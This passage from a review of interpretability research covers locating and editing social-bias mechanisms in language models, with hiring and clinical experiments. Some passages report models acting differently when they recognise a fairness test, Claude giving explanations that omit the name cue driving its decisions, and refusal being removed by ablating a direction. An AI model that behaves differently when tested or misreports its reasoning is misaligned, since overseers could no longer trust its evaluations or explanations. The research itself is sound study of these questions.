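Tumurchuluun and colleagues ran a test of this kind for other social categories, including age, disability and gender identity. They gave three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters the same question with a stereotyped answer ("grandfather") and with the alternative ("grandson"), then selected the features whose activations differed most. Of the 139 selected features with public labels, 123 had a label that matched the category. These matches don't establish that the features represent stereotypes, because a feature that only responds to words for old people would pass the same selection.

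The researchers then removed features one at a time and measured the change on SHADES, a separate test of stereotypes in several languages. They used four sets of SAEs, two of them trained on the same Llama model.

| Model and training text of the SAEs | Average change in bias | Removals that lowered bias | Statistically significant reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | −0.055 | 62.5% | 9.6% |
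| Gemma 2 9B, English | −0.016 | 58.1% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, multilingual | −0.0008 | 50.6% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multilingual | +0.0002 | 43.4% | 1.8% |

At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce significant reductions in about 2.5% of tests, so only the first row is clearly better than chance. The two Llama rows use the same model but differ greatly, so the result depends on how researchers divide the activations into features. The direction of the effect also varied. Removing disability features raised measured bias by 0.280 on average with the English Llama SAEs and lowered it by 0.090 with the Gemma SAEs.

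No feature had a consistent effect across social categories. The criterion was strict. A feature's effects had to vary by less than half their average size, so a feature with weak, noisy effects would fail. The intervention also replaced each activation with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, which could shift the bias score. Removing random features from the same SAEs would have shown the size of any such shift.

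### Choosing features by correlation or by effect

Shan and Mueller (2025) asked in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* whether removing features can reduce stereotypes without making a model worse at recognising demographic groups. They gave the chat version of Gemma 2 9B lists of eight names or jobs and told it to write a race or a gender after each. The 400 names came with race and gender labels, so the researchers could count correct answers. A job has no race or gender, so a strong preference for one answer is a stereotype. The model also assigned an education level to each of the 41 jobs, a task in which some differences between jobs are legitimate.

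For each job, they measured bias by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the model's distribution of labels P with a reference distribution R:

KL = Σ P(c) log₂ [P(c) / R(c)]

The sum runs over the possible labels c. The reference was an equal split for race and gender, and US labour statistics for education. A model that always labels nurses female scores 1, and one that labels half of them female scores 0. With four races the maximum is 2. (The study does not state the base of the logarithm, but its highest race score is possible in base 2 and not with natural logarithms.)

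Shan and Mueller used two methods to select 100 features per layer. The correlation method chose features whose activations rose or fell with a particular demographic label. The attribution method used gradients to estimate how much removing each feature would change the log probability of the model's answer. They also tried removing only the features that both methods selected. The table shows the results of setting each group of features to zero. Before any removal, the model labelled 94.9% of names correctly for race and 87.3% for gender.

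| Features selected on | Method | Names labelled correctly | Change in job stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race of names | Effect | 92.9% | −34.2% |
| Race of names | Correlation | 95.2% | +23.6% |
| Race of names | Both | 95.1% | +96.0% |
| Race of jobs | Effect | 94.3% | −23.1% |
| Race of jobs | Correlation | 81.1% | +11.1% |
| Gender of names | Effect | 88.0% | −6.1% |
| Gender of names | Correlation | 87.5% | −4.4% |
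| Gender of jobs | Effect | 87.3% | −3.5% |
| Gender of jobs | Correlation | 87.6% | +0.6% |

Selecting features by effect cut racial stereotypes about jobs by up to a third but lowered accuracy on names by two points. Selecting them by correlation made the stereotypes worse. For gender, the best result was a 6.1% reduction, nearly all of it from three jobs (cook, CEO and supervisor). Most other jobs showed no change.

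Removing the features that both methods had selected on racial names nearly doubled racial bias, but removing the whole effect-based set, which includes all of those features, reduced bias. Adding up the effects of removing each part of a group of features therefore can't predict the effect of removing the whole group.

For education, however, selecting features by correlation worked better than selecting them by effect. Removing the features selected by correlation lowered education bias by 30.7%, while removing those selected by effect raised it by 75.5%. After the effect-based removal, the model defaulted to one common answer. For example, it had given teachers a bachelor's degree 75% of the time and a master's 25%, and now gave them a bachelor's every time. The same removal lowered gender and racial stereotypes by about 10% each, so a developer who checked only those would have missed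 the rise in education bias.

A lower education score is not always an improvement either. After the correlation-based removal, the model gave lawyers a doctoral degree 43% of the time, down from 100%, and otherwise a bachelor's or master's. Lawyers in the United States normally need a professional law degree, which is grouped with doctorates in official statistics.

### How far the result supports separate mechanisms

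Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotypes and demographic recognition depend on independent mechanisms. The race results fit this conclusion when the model wrote the label after the word, but not when it had to write the label first. In that format, every removal of race features increased racial bias and substantially lowered accuracy on names.

Removing features also damaged the output. Effect-based removal raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, by 30% on average and by 70.5% for the features selected on the gender of jobs. The removal that gave the best result on race raised it by only 3.4%. In the tests on race and jobs, 73.6% of the answers were valid labels. The researchers discarded the rest, including replies such as "Unknown", which is arguably the best answer to a question about a janitor's race.

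Surprisingly, the labels of the most influential features refer to dates, numbers, technical terms and programming syntax, and none refers to race or gender. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model treats formal language as a sign of competence and associates competence with particular groups. A simpler possibility is that some of these features help the model produce a neatly formatted list, which would also explain the rise in perplexity.

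The study also tested the model on Winogender, a set of sentences that require working out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the right answer conflicts with the usual gender of the occupation. Removing the effect-based set of features raised accuracy on these from 69.6% to 79.6%. Removing the correlation-based and overlapping sets raised it almost as much, to 78.6% and 78.3%, although this had done little or nothing to reduce gender stereotypes about jobs. The study did not test removing a random set, which would show whether the choice of features mattered at all.

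### Fairer answers or fewer answers

A model can also lower its bias score by declining to answer. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, show that BBQ's score for questions without enough information is a product of two quantities:

score = (share of questions answered) × (2 × share of those answers that fit the stereotype − 1)

If a model answers half as many questions, its score halves even if its preferences stay the same. The researchers tested this in Qwen2.5 7B by removing a direction computed from the difference in means between stereotyped and other answers. The last column of the table is the score divided by the share of questions answered, calculated from their figures.

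| Category | BBQ score, before and after | Questions answered, before and after | Preference among answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 0.373, 0.020 | 89%, 54% | 0.42, 0.04 |
| Age | 0.344, 0.101 | 98%, 65% | 0.35, 0.15 |
| Religion | 0.075, 0.072 | 85%, 49% | 0.09, 0.15 |

For socioeconomic status and age, both the model's preference and its willingness to answer weakened. For religion, the score hardly changed because the model answered far fewer questions but its answers became more stereotyped. The drop in answers accounted for more than half the change in score in 17% of the 99 combinations of settings, and for all of it in 11%.

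Choosing "unknown" is an error when the text contains the answer. In a test of 1,500 such questions, steering switched 20.8% of the model's choices to "unknown". Anthropic's neutrality feature may have had the same effect, since a model that chooses "unknown" more often would have lower bias scores and could lose some accuracy. Anthropic does not report how often Claude chose "unknown".

The problem depends on the model. In Llama 3.2 3B, the same kind of steering barely changed how often the model answered, and in all six categories tested, the model's scores fell on questions that gave enough information to answer.

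Li and colleagues also built a direction from gradients, based on how a push would change the model's preference between the stereotyped answer and the other answer. In Qwen2.5 7B, it changed the preference four times as much as the difference in means did, while disturbing the answer rate only a fourteenth as much. The two directions were nearly perpendicular (cosine −0.016). Like the race results in Gemma, these results support choosing what to change by its effect on the output. But on questions about age, a one-line written instruction cut stereotyped answers from 50.9% to 39.6%, more than removing the difference in means did (to 43.0%).

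Two other 2026 studies suggest the same for neurons, although they used different models and tests. D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, selected neurons in GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B that responded to stereotyped sentences or helped a probe recognise them, and found that ablating these neurons had little effect on the output. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) instead used attribution to select neurons in Llama 3.1 and 3.2. It reduced bias on BBQ questions that lacked enough information to answer, and accuracy barely fell on questions that had enough, so the models had not simply stopped answering.

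Steering can also reduce bias that BBQ does not cover. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) examined six models' tendency to switch to standard American English when continuing text written in African American English. Steering reduced one measure of this bias by 7% to 21%, while fine-tuning with low-rank adapters reduced it by 3% to 10%. The steered models still continued in African American English only 50% to 66% of the time.

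## Race and gender in hiring and clinical decisions

The paired texts that researchers use to measure social bias can also test decisions, such as whether to interview a job applicant. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) used such pairs to compare telling a model not to discriminate with editing its activations so that race and gender had little influence. The instructions seemed to work in simple tests but failed in more realistic ones, where the edit still worked.

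### How company details brought the bias back

The researchers took 111 real résumés from people in information technology and gave each a name and pronouns that suggested a Black or White, male or female candidate. A model decided whether to interview each candidate. They measured bias as the difference between two groups' interview rates, in percentage points. The models included three commercial ones (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open ones (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B).

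Karvonen and Marks included one of four anti-bias instructions in every prompt, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement on fair hiring. With a simple prompt, the gap between Black and White candidates was at most about two points in the open models. They then added a company's name, the job's location and text from the company's careers page. With Meta's description, Mistral's gap rose from 2 to 11 points, and the commercial models had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

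The gaps were hard to predict. When the commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering, Meta's description no longer produced a measurable gap. The gap returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

The models' explanations did not reveal the bias either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but race and gender never appeared in its reasoning. In one pair of résumés that were identical except for the name, it accepted "Tamika Williams" because her skills from government work were transferable and rejected "Todd Baker" partly because his experience was in government.

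The instructions may never have removed the influence of names. The simple prompt could have hidden it, because the open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates. A name that slightly shifts a model's assessment changes the decision only for candidates near the cut-off, and few candidates are near it when almost all are accepted. Mistral, whose gap grew most, went from accepting 87% of candidates to 40%. The experiment does not separate the effect of a lower acceptance rate from the influence of the company text itself.

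### Setting race and gender to a midpoint

To find the directions to edit, Karvonen and Marks ran the open models on short invented scenarios about hiring, credit and similar decisions, which Tamkin and colleagues had published in 2023. At each layer, they averaged the activations over all tokens for each group. If r₊ and r₋ are the averages for two groups, the direction u and the midpoint b are

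u = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + ε), rescaled to length 1

b = (r₊·u + r₋·u) / 2

Here σ is the standard deviation of each number in the activations, so numbers that vary a lot count for less, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Without σ, u would be the ordinary difference in means. While the model read a résumé, the researchers changed the activation x at every token and every layer:

x → x − (x·u_race − b_race) u_race − (x·u_gender − b_gender) u_gender

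If the average projection on the race direction is 6 for White candidates and 2 for Black candidates, the edit moves every activation's projection to the midpoint, 4. The result is exact only if the race and gender directions are at right angles. Ablation, which Arditi's team used on the refusal direction, would set the projection to 0, which may be far from any value the model normally produces. In early trials, ablation worked in Gemma 2 and Mistral but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

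The midpoint edit reduced the gaps to under one point in most tests and under 2.5 points in all of them. When names gave no clue to race, the models favoured candidates who listed an affiliation with Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those who listed Georgetown or Emory. The edit largely closed this gap too, which is the researchers' main evidence that the gap came from race rather than the colleges' prestige.

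The table gives the cost in general knowledge (MMLU) and the change in how many candidates each model accepted. All figures are percentages.

| Model | MMLU, before and after | Accepted with simple prompt, before and after | Accepted with realistic prompt, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9, 79.8 | 86.9, 85.5 | 39.7, 32.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7, 75.2 | 95.2, 94.9 | 79.6, 79.3 |
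| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3, 76.2 | 92.8, 94.6 | 83.1, 86.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2, 69.5 | 85.6, 84.9 | 53.5, 67.0 |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the last column mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the result for Gemma 3 12B. Raising one group's acceptance rate to match the other's raises the average by only half the gap. Even if the race and gender gaps had both been 11 points, closing them this way would have raised the average by at most 11 points, but it rose by 13.5. The edit apparently also made this model more lenient. A comparison with random directions would show whether any edit of this size has that effect.

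The two directions carry a demographic cue about the candidate. They do not show which components turn this cue into a higher or lower assessment, but the edit does not require identifying them. If a decision depends only on the candidate's qualifications and a demographic cue, holding the cue constant gives two candidates with the same qualifications the same decision, however the model would have used the cue. Covering the names on job applications relies on the same principle.

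### A race subspace that transferred poorly

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with two smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They tested the models on short invented profiles of university and job applicants. Gemma admitted 62% of university applicants with White names and 50% of those with Black names. Telling it not to discriminate more than doubled its measured bias in hiring, and several other fairness instructions made it reject everyone.

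The researchers looked for a subspace (a set of directions) that represented race at the last token of the prompt. They trained it so that copying its contents from one applicant's run into another's would produce the decision the model makes when only the name changes. In Gemma, the best subspace had 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions and gave the expected decision in up to 85% of tests. To reduce bias, they replaced its contents with the average over applicants of all races.

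The bias score in the table measures how much decisions vary across four races for the same qualifications, from 0 (not at all) to 50.

| Test in Gemma 2B | Bias score, before and after | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 13.5, 5.8 | +5.0 |
| Hiring | 8.6, 5.3 | +2.3 |
| Hiring, using the admissions subspace | 7.3, 2.7 | +4.3 |
| Admissions, profile written as a list | 9.5, 3.1 | −37.2 |
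| Admissions, race stated in the profile | 22.3, 4.8 | +20.5 |

The last three rows show whether a subspace found on one kind of admissions prompt works elsewhere. The subspace also worked for hiring, but when the profile was a list, the bias score fell only because Gemma rejected almost everyone. A bias score therefore means little without the acceptance rate, because a model that rejects every applicant will score as unbiased. When the profile stated the applicant's race, averaging the whole activation worked about as well as averaging the subspace.

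Karvonen and Marks's directions transferred better, from invented scenarios to real résumés. This might be because they used larger models or because they edited every token and layer. Another possible reason is that Nguyen and Tan trained their subspace to reproduce changes in the decision, just before the model gives its answer. The subspace may contain part of the biased judgement, such as how much race has already raised or lowered the applicant's chances, which could depend more on the task's format.

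### Which way the bias runs

Gemma 2B favoured White applicants over Black ones, while the larger models did the opposite. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) was a larger audit of 14 models, using about 24,000 pairs of applicants matched to real job advertisements. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, chose White-sounding names 2.1 points more often. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no significant gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.0 points. Most of these models also favoured women. Gao, Jiang and Yan suggest that changes in chat training caused the reversal, but they did not test this.

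Results from the United States may not hold elsewhere. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés for Singapore. The models could still infer ethnicity from the languages listed and gender from hobbies. They favoured résumés associated with Chinese and Caucasian men over those associated with Malay and Indian women, and asking for a rationale did not reliably reduce this bias.

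*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) tested three recent models and found no difference between Black and White candidates that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. However, when asked to classify the task, the models always identified its most transparent version as a fairness test. When they saw one candidate at a time, they did so less often, from 10% of the time for Sonnet 5 to 96% for Gemini. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

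None of these audits repeats the internal edit, but they suggest an advantage of moving activations to a midpoint. This method works the same way whichever group the model favours, whereas pushing activations towards one group would require knowing the direction and size of the bias in advance.

### Gender and race in descriptions of patients

Doctors sometimes need to consider a patient's sex or ancestry, so a clinical model cannot always ignore them. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for the components of OLMo 7B, an open model, that carry this information. When they asked the model to write short descriptions of invented patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 98% of the patients it described were women, compared with about 64% of real patients in the United States.

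The researchers took the output of a single feed-forward block, at layer 18, for the word "Male" in "The patient is Male" and copied it into the prompt at the last token of the disease's name. The copied output had little effect at its original strength, but at twice that strength or more, the model made every patient male with almost no loss of fluency. Activations for "prostate", from a prompt about prostate cancer, worked as well. They also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about jobs such as nurse and secretary. The layer therefore seems to carry a general cue for gender, but because the cue had to be amplified, it is unclear how much the model relies on this layer alone.

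Race was harder to change. Patching had an effect at layer 4 and around layers 18 to 20. The table shows results for hepatitis B, for which the model normally described 74% of patients as Asian.

| Race copied into the prompt | Share of patients without patching | Layer 4, doubled | Layer 19, doubled | Best result with several layers at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2% | 88% | 32% | 73% |
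| White | 10% | 48% | 26% | 61% |
| Hispanic | 1% | 99% | 2% | 98% |

Ahsan and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of race is more spread out than its representation of gender. They base this partly on the finding that patching several neighbouring layers at once worked better on average. The table gives mixed support for this, since the best result for Black patients came from patching a single layer.

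They also used patching to test whether these cues affect clinical judgements. They gave OLMo 1,000 hospital summaries of patients with anxiety and asked whether each patient was at risk of depression. They copied the patient's gender or race into the activations instead of stating it. The model predicted a risk 3.5 points more often for women than for men, and 8.3 points more often for Black patients than for white ones. In a test of diagnosis that used one medical case for each comparison, the average rank of the correct answer differed by 0.24 places between men and women and by 0.08 between Black and white patients. These experiments show that the cue influences the judgement, but they do not locate the components that turn it into a higher estimate of risk.

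Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, asked three other open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to infer a patient's race from sentences in clinical notes that mentioned only a language or country. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Qwen2.5 7B made far fewer errors, mostly of the same kind. Mistral 7B mostly mislabelled White patients as Black. In each model, the researchers then forced strongly negative activations in late-layer neurons that promote words for the wrongly chosen group, such as "Asian" or "African". This corrected about 80% of the targeted errors in Llama, 75% in Mistral and all of them in Qwen2.5.

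Neurons that promote a group's name shortly before the model answers should affect that answer. The test covered only patients the model had misclassified, so it doesn't show how many correct answers the change would make wrong. It also examined how the model recognizes race, not how race affects treatment. Hu and colleagues argue that representing race is not a problem in itself, and that bias arises from how a model uses the representation. They found race cues spread over many neurons. Zhang and colleagues similarly report in their survey that biases other than gender bias often have no single location.

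### From invented patients to hospital notes

Removing a race cue worked much better on invented patients than on real notes. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) searched Gemma 2 2B and 9B for SAE features that predict whether a hospital patient is Black. Only 4.3% of the notes state the patient's race. The best single feature had an AUROC of 0.63 in the 2B model and 0.72 in the 9B model. It was active on "African American", but also on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

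Strengthening this feature made the models more likely to predict that a patient would become belligerent, by 51 points in the 2B model and 80 in the 9B model. Strengthening features for white patients lowered the rate by 1 point in the 2B model and raised it by 9 in the 9B model. Race never appeared as a reason in the models' explanations. The changes in rate show that the feature can influence the models' predictions, although strengthening it may have pushed it beyond its normal range.

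The researchers next removed the feature while the models described invented patients, and compared this with instructing the models to avoid stereotypes. The table gives the share of patients described as Black.

| Condition | Model | No intervention | Instruction | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Gemma 2 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | Gemma 2 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
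| Uterine fibroids | Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

In more realistic tasks, the models read a hospital note and judged whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions, or read a case and decided whether to give pain medication. Changing the stated race shifted the models' preference for "yes" over "no" in all five combinations of task and model. When Ahsan and Wallace removed seven race-related features from the 2B model and nine from the 9B model, three of the five racial gaps did not change. The gap for fibroids fell by about a tenth and the gap for gestational hypertension by about a sixth. Removing the features at five layers instead of one did not help. A written instruction reduced the gap in four of the five cases, but in the cocaine task it overcorrected.

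The researchers suggest that race is more dispersed in long notes and more entangled with medical concepts. The choice of features may also matter. They selected features by their labels, and these features had little effect on the answers even before anyone used them to try to reduce bias. A difference in means, like the one Karvonen and Marks used, could include race information that the SAE divides among features without obvious labels. Testing the midpoint edit on these notes would help separate the two explanations, but nobody has yet reported doing so.

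### When a model fails to recognise race

Removing a demographic cue can be a mistake if the model needs it to avoid bias. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3 70B on two kinds of question about stereotypes. Explicit questions asked whether the model agreed that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". Implicit questions asked it to pair the words itself. An unbiased model would give stereotyped answers to near 0% of the explicit questions and near 50% of the implicit ones.

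| Test | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Sun and colleagues found that chat training reduced explicit bias but increased implicit bias. To find out why, they took activations for "black" and "white" from the 8B base and chat models and copied them into a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. Activations from the base model favoured neither answer strongly, while those from the chat model favoured colour. They suggest that the chat model shows implicit bias because it does not represent the test questions as being about race, so its safety training has no effect.

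Strengthening the racial meaning of "black" and "white" reduced implicit bias in the 8B chat model. Replacing the activations for the two words with those from the phrase "Race: black and white" lowered it from 97.3% to 71.2%, and fine-tuning on 431 examples that treated the words as racial terms lowered it to 42.4%. Changes to early layers worked best. Fine-tuning all layers also raised the share of responses without a clear answer from 0.7% to 16.8%.

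However, the implicit test may mostly measure associations with colours. When the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the chat model scored 38.5%, below the neutral value. When the prompt made clear that "black" and "white" meant colours, it scored 93.6%, almost the same as in the original test. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial. On a narrower definition, the experiment shows that chat training changed how the model interprets two ambiguous words, which is weaker evidence that the training made the model more biased against Black people.

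### When removing a signal should reduce bias

Removing a signal can help in one model and do harm in another, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the gap between two groups is the sum of two effects, one that passes through the signal researchers remove and one that passes through everything else. After removal, only the second effect remains. The numbers in this example are invented, and positive numbers favour White candidates.

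| Situation | Effect through the removed signal | Effect through other cues | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The signal is the only source of bias | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Other cues also carry the bias | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| The signal triggers a correction | −3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

In the last situation, a model that looked fair becomes biased because the removal disables its correction. *Aligned but Blind* points to this danger. It could also have arisen in the hiring experiments if chat training had taught the models to favour Black candidates to offset an older bias against them. Removing the race signal would then have exposed the older bias. The gaps after the edit were close to zero, so any such bias in these tests was small or also passed through the edited directions.

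Removing demographic information also does harm when that information is relevant. Some diseases are more common in certain groups, and Ahsan and Wallace warn that forcing equal predictions for every group could hide real clinical differences. Shan and Mueller define the aim as reducing a feature's influence only where it should not affect the answer. The midpoint edit can't make that distinction by itself, because it changes every token in every prompt. But a developer could switch it on for résumé screening and leave it off for medical questions.

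## Why finding a component often does not give control of the behaviour

Karvonen and Marks changed hiring decisions without finding the parts of the model that turn race and gender into a judgement. More often, researchers find a component that predicts a behaviour well but gives little control over it. The table compares nine attempts, three for each behaviour.

| Behaviour and source | What they found | How well it predicts | Does changing it change the behaviour? | Is it unique? | Control and cost |
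|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination: Ferrando and colleagues | SAE features for known and unknown names | AUROC 0.87 and 0.75 | Yes at high strength, with no clear effect at natural values | No, a difference in means carries more of the signal | The model declines far more often, sometimes even about famous people |
| Hallucination: Gao and colleagues | H-neurons, under 0.1% of all neurons | 63–84% accuracy on real questions | Compliance shifts by 2 to 3 points per unit of scaling | No, most correlate closely with other neurons | No reliable drop in errors |
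| Hallucination: Prasad and colleagues | Probes for false claims | AUROC 0.94 in validation | Used as a reward, not for steering | Not tested | 58% fewer false claims with training and monitoring, 2 points lost on MMLU |
| Harmful compliance: Arditi and colleagues | Refusal direction | Falls when an odd string of text defeats refusal | Yes, both ways, in 13 models | No, many other directions work | Removal ends most refusals with little other damage, but adding it causes over-refusal |
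| Harmful compliance: Zhao and colleagues | Harmfulness direction | Detects 75% of persuasively worded requests in one model | Yes, it shifts refusals and answers about harm | Not tested | Adding it causes over-refusal |
| Harmful compliance: Chen and colleagues | Safety neurons, 3–6% of all neurons | Chosen by change in training, not by prediction | Yes, copying them recovers 67–104% of the safety gain | Stable across training runs, substitutes not tested | Safer replies, but less helpful ones on provocative questions |
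| Social bias: Vig and colleagues | Ten attention heads in GPT-2 small | Chosen by effect, not by prediction | Yes, patching ten matches patching all 144 | No, a later search chose mostly later layers | Not tested |
| Social bias: Durmus and colleagues | 29 SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet | Labels describe the texts that activate them | Yes, but not always as the label suggests | Not tested | Two features tended to lower all nine kinds of bias, but ability fell at high strengths |
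| Social bias: Karvonen and Marks | Race and gender directions | No detection score | Yes, hiring gaps fell from as much as 11 points to under 2.5 | Not tested | Works in hiring, with up to 3.7 points lost on MMLU |

Single directions have worked better for controlling refusal and demographic cues than hallucination, probably because those changes require less information. Refusals are much the same whatever the request, so one direction can produce them, and holding a demographic cue constant requires no new information either. Correcting a false answer requires the right fact, and one direction applied to thousands of questions cannot contain all their answers. When steering has reduced hallucination, it has mostly done so by making models decline to answer, which is close to refusal.

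The standards for success also differ between refusal and hallucination. Researchers count removing a refusal as a success if the model answers, whereas a useful intervention against hallucination has to stop wrong answers and keep right ones. Steering with directions does much worse on refusal under a similar standard. When Joad and colleagues tested whether it helped models refuse the right requests, accuracy stayed near 50%.

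### Many directions can read one property

Suppose the average activations for two groups of inputs differ by a vector δ. A direction w separates the groups if w·δ is large compared with the spread of activations along w, and in a space of thousands of dimensions many directions meet this condition. As with an SAE feature, a small push of size α along w changes the output by about α(g·w), where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the activations. Training a probe fits w to δ without taking g into account.

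For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers, which are close to (10, 10) before a false answer and (0, 0) before a true one. Suppose also that later layers use only the first number. A probe that reads only the second number detects every false answer, but changing that number has no effect.

Joshi and colleagues describe this as a problem of identifiability. Several explanations fit the available evidence equally well, and more evidence of the same kind cannot narrow them down. They compare it to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

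Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, give an example from outside safety. People take different risks after a gain or loss depending on whether it is still on paper or has been settled. Using 756 pairs of prompts, they computed the difference in Gemma 3 4B's mean activations between the two situations. The resulting direction also distinguished the situations in new prompts, including some written by another model. They then steered the model along this direction while it chose a bet from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change in the bet was zero at every steering strength, and the average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs whichever way they steered.

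This doesn't show that the model ignores the distinction, because the intervention may have been too weak. The researchers steered at one layer and only at the last token, and similar steering hardly changed the answer even when they asked the model directly whether the outcome was settled. Gemma also may never have had the human tendency, since the 54,450 responses the researchers collected from various models did not reproduce it.

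### Other components carry the same information

A behaviour can persist after a component is removed because other components have the same effect. Suppose that a model refuses when a score exceeds 5, and three components each add 4. Removing one leaves 8, so the model still refuses, and it stops only when a second is removed. But adding 6 at any one place produces a refusal even when all three components contribute nothing. This could explain why researchers often find it easier to induce a behaviour than to remove it. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, Che and Li found that the direction for unknown names was almost enough to make the model decline, but hardly necessary.

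Some substitutes are inactive until another component is removed. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite 2023 work by McGrath and colleagues that found later components that compensate when an earlier one is missing. A search based on normal activations would overlook such a backup, because it contributes nothing on a normal run. This happened with refusal in Gemma and Llama, where some features became active only after Prakash and colleagues had removed others.

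### Components serve other tasks too

Adding αd to the residual stream also moves the activation along every direction that is not at right angles to d. If u is the direction for another property, and both d and u have length 1, the projection on u changes by

α(d·u)

A push of 400 units along one direction also produces a shift of 40 units along another property's direction if the cosine between the two is 0.1. With thousands of properties in the same space, some overlap is unavoidable. Sparse features can also overlap, because SAE training does not limit how similar two features can be.

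Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, used public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B to repeat some of Anthropic's work on features. They reproduced the basic results but had difficulty telling features with similar themes apart. They also describe an example from Anthropic's original study, in which raising a feature for transport infrastructure to five times its maximum changed Claude's advice on getting to a nearby shop from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge". The reply changed in line with the feature's label, but the advice got worse.

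### Patches that open an unused route

An intervention can also produce the expected change through a part of the network that the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The signal passes through h₃. The unit h₁ varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The unit h₂ could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. The table shows the results of running the network on x = 1 with activations patched in from a run on x = 5.

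| What the experimenter patches | h₁, h₂, h₃ after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| h₁ | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The direction midway between h₁ and h₂ | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Patching along the mixed direction looks as successful as patching h₃. The patch transfers the difference between the two inputs from h₁ to h₂, which changes the output. Someone who tested only this direction could conclude that the network stores x there.

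Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. In their test sentences, Mary and John go to a shop, John gives something to someone, and the model has to name that person. The right answer is Mary, the name that has appeared only once. They used gradient descent to find two directions that make the model choose the wrong name when patched, one in a feed-forward block that earlier work had found unimportant for this task and one in the residual stream. Most of the block's hidden activity cannot affect anything directly, because its output weights compress 3,072 dimensions to 768. They therefore removed the part of each direction that has no direct effect and patched again.

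| What they patched | Fall in the preference for the right name | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| The whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| A direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the model scores the wrong name higher than the right one on average. Replacing the whole block slightly improved the model's performance, but replacing one direction inside it made performance considerably worse. Most of that effect disappeared without the disconnected part, while the direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect.

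In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and argue that such directions reflect how networks distribute information. They also argue that the test can reject a sound direction. In the toy network, the part of h₃ connected to the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with it raises the output only from 1 to 1.8.

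That figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it to length 1 would strengthen their objection, but rescaling does the opposite and gives an output of 5. The misleading mixture also gives 5 when treated this way, because its connected part points in the same direction. Both directions therefore pass the rescaled test, and this network is too simple to settle the dispute. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial here, because a change of coordinates can swap the roles of the directions.

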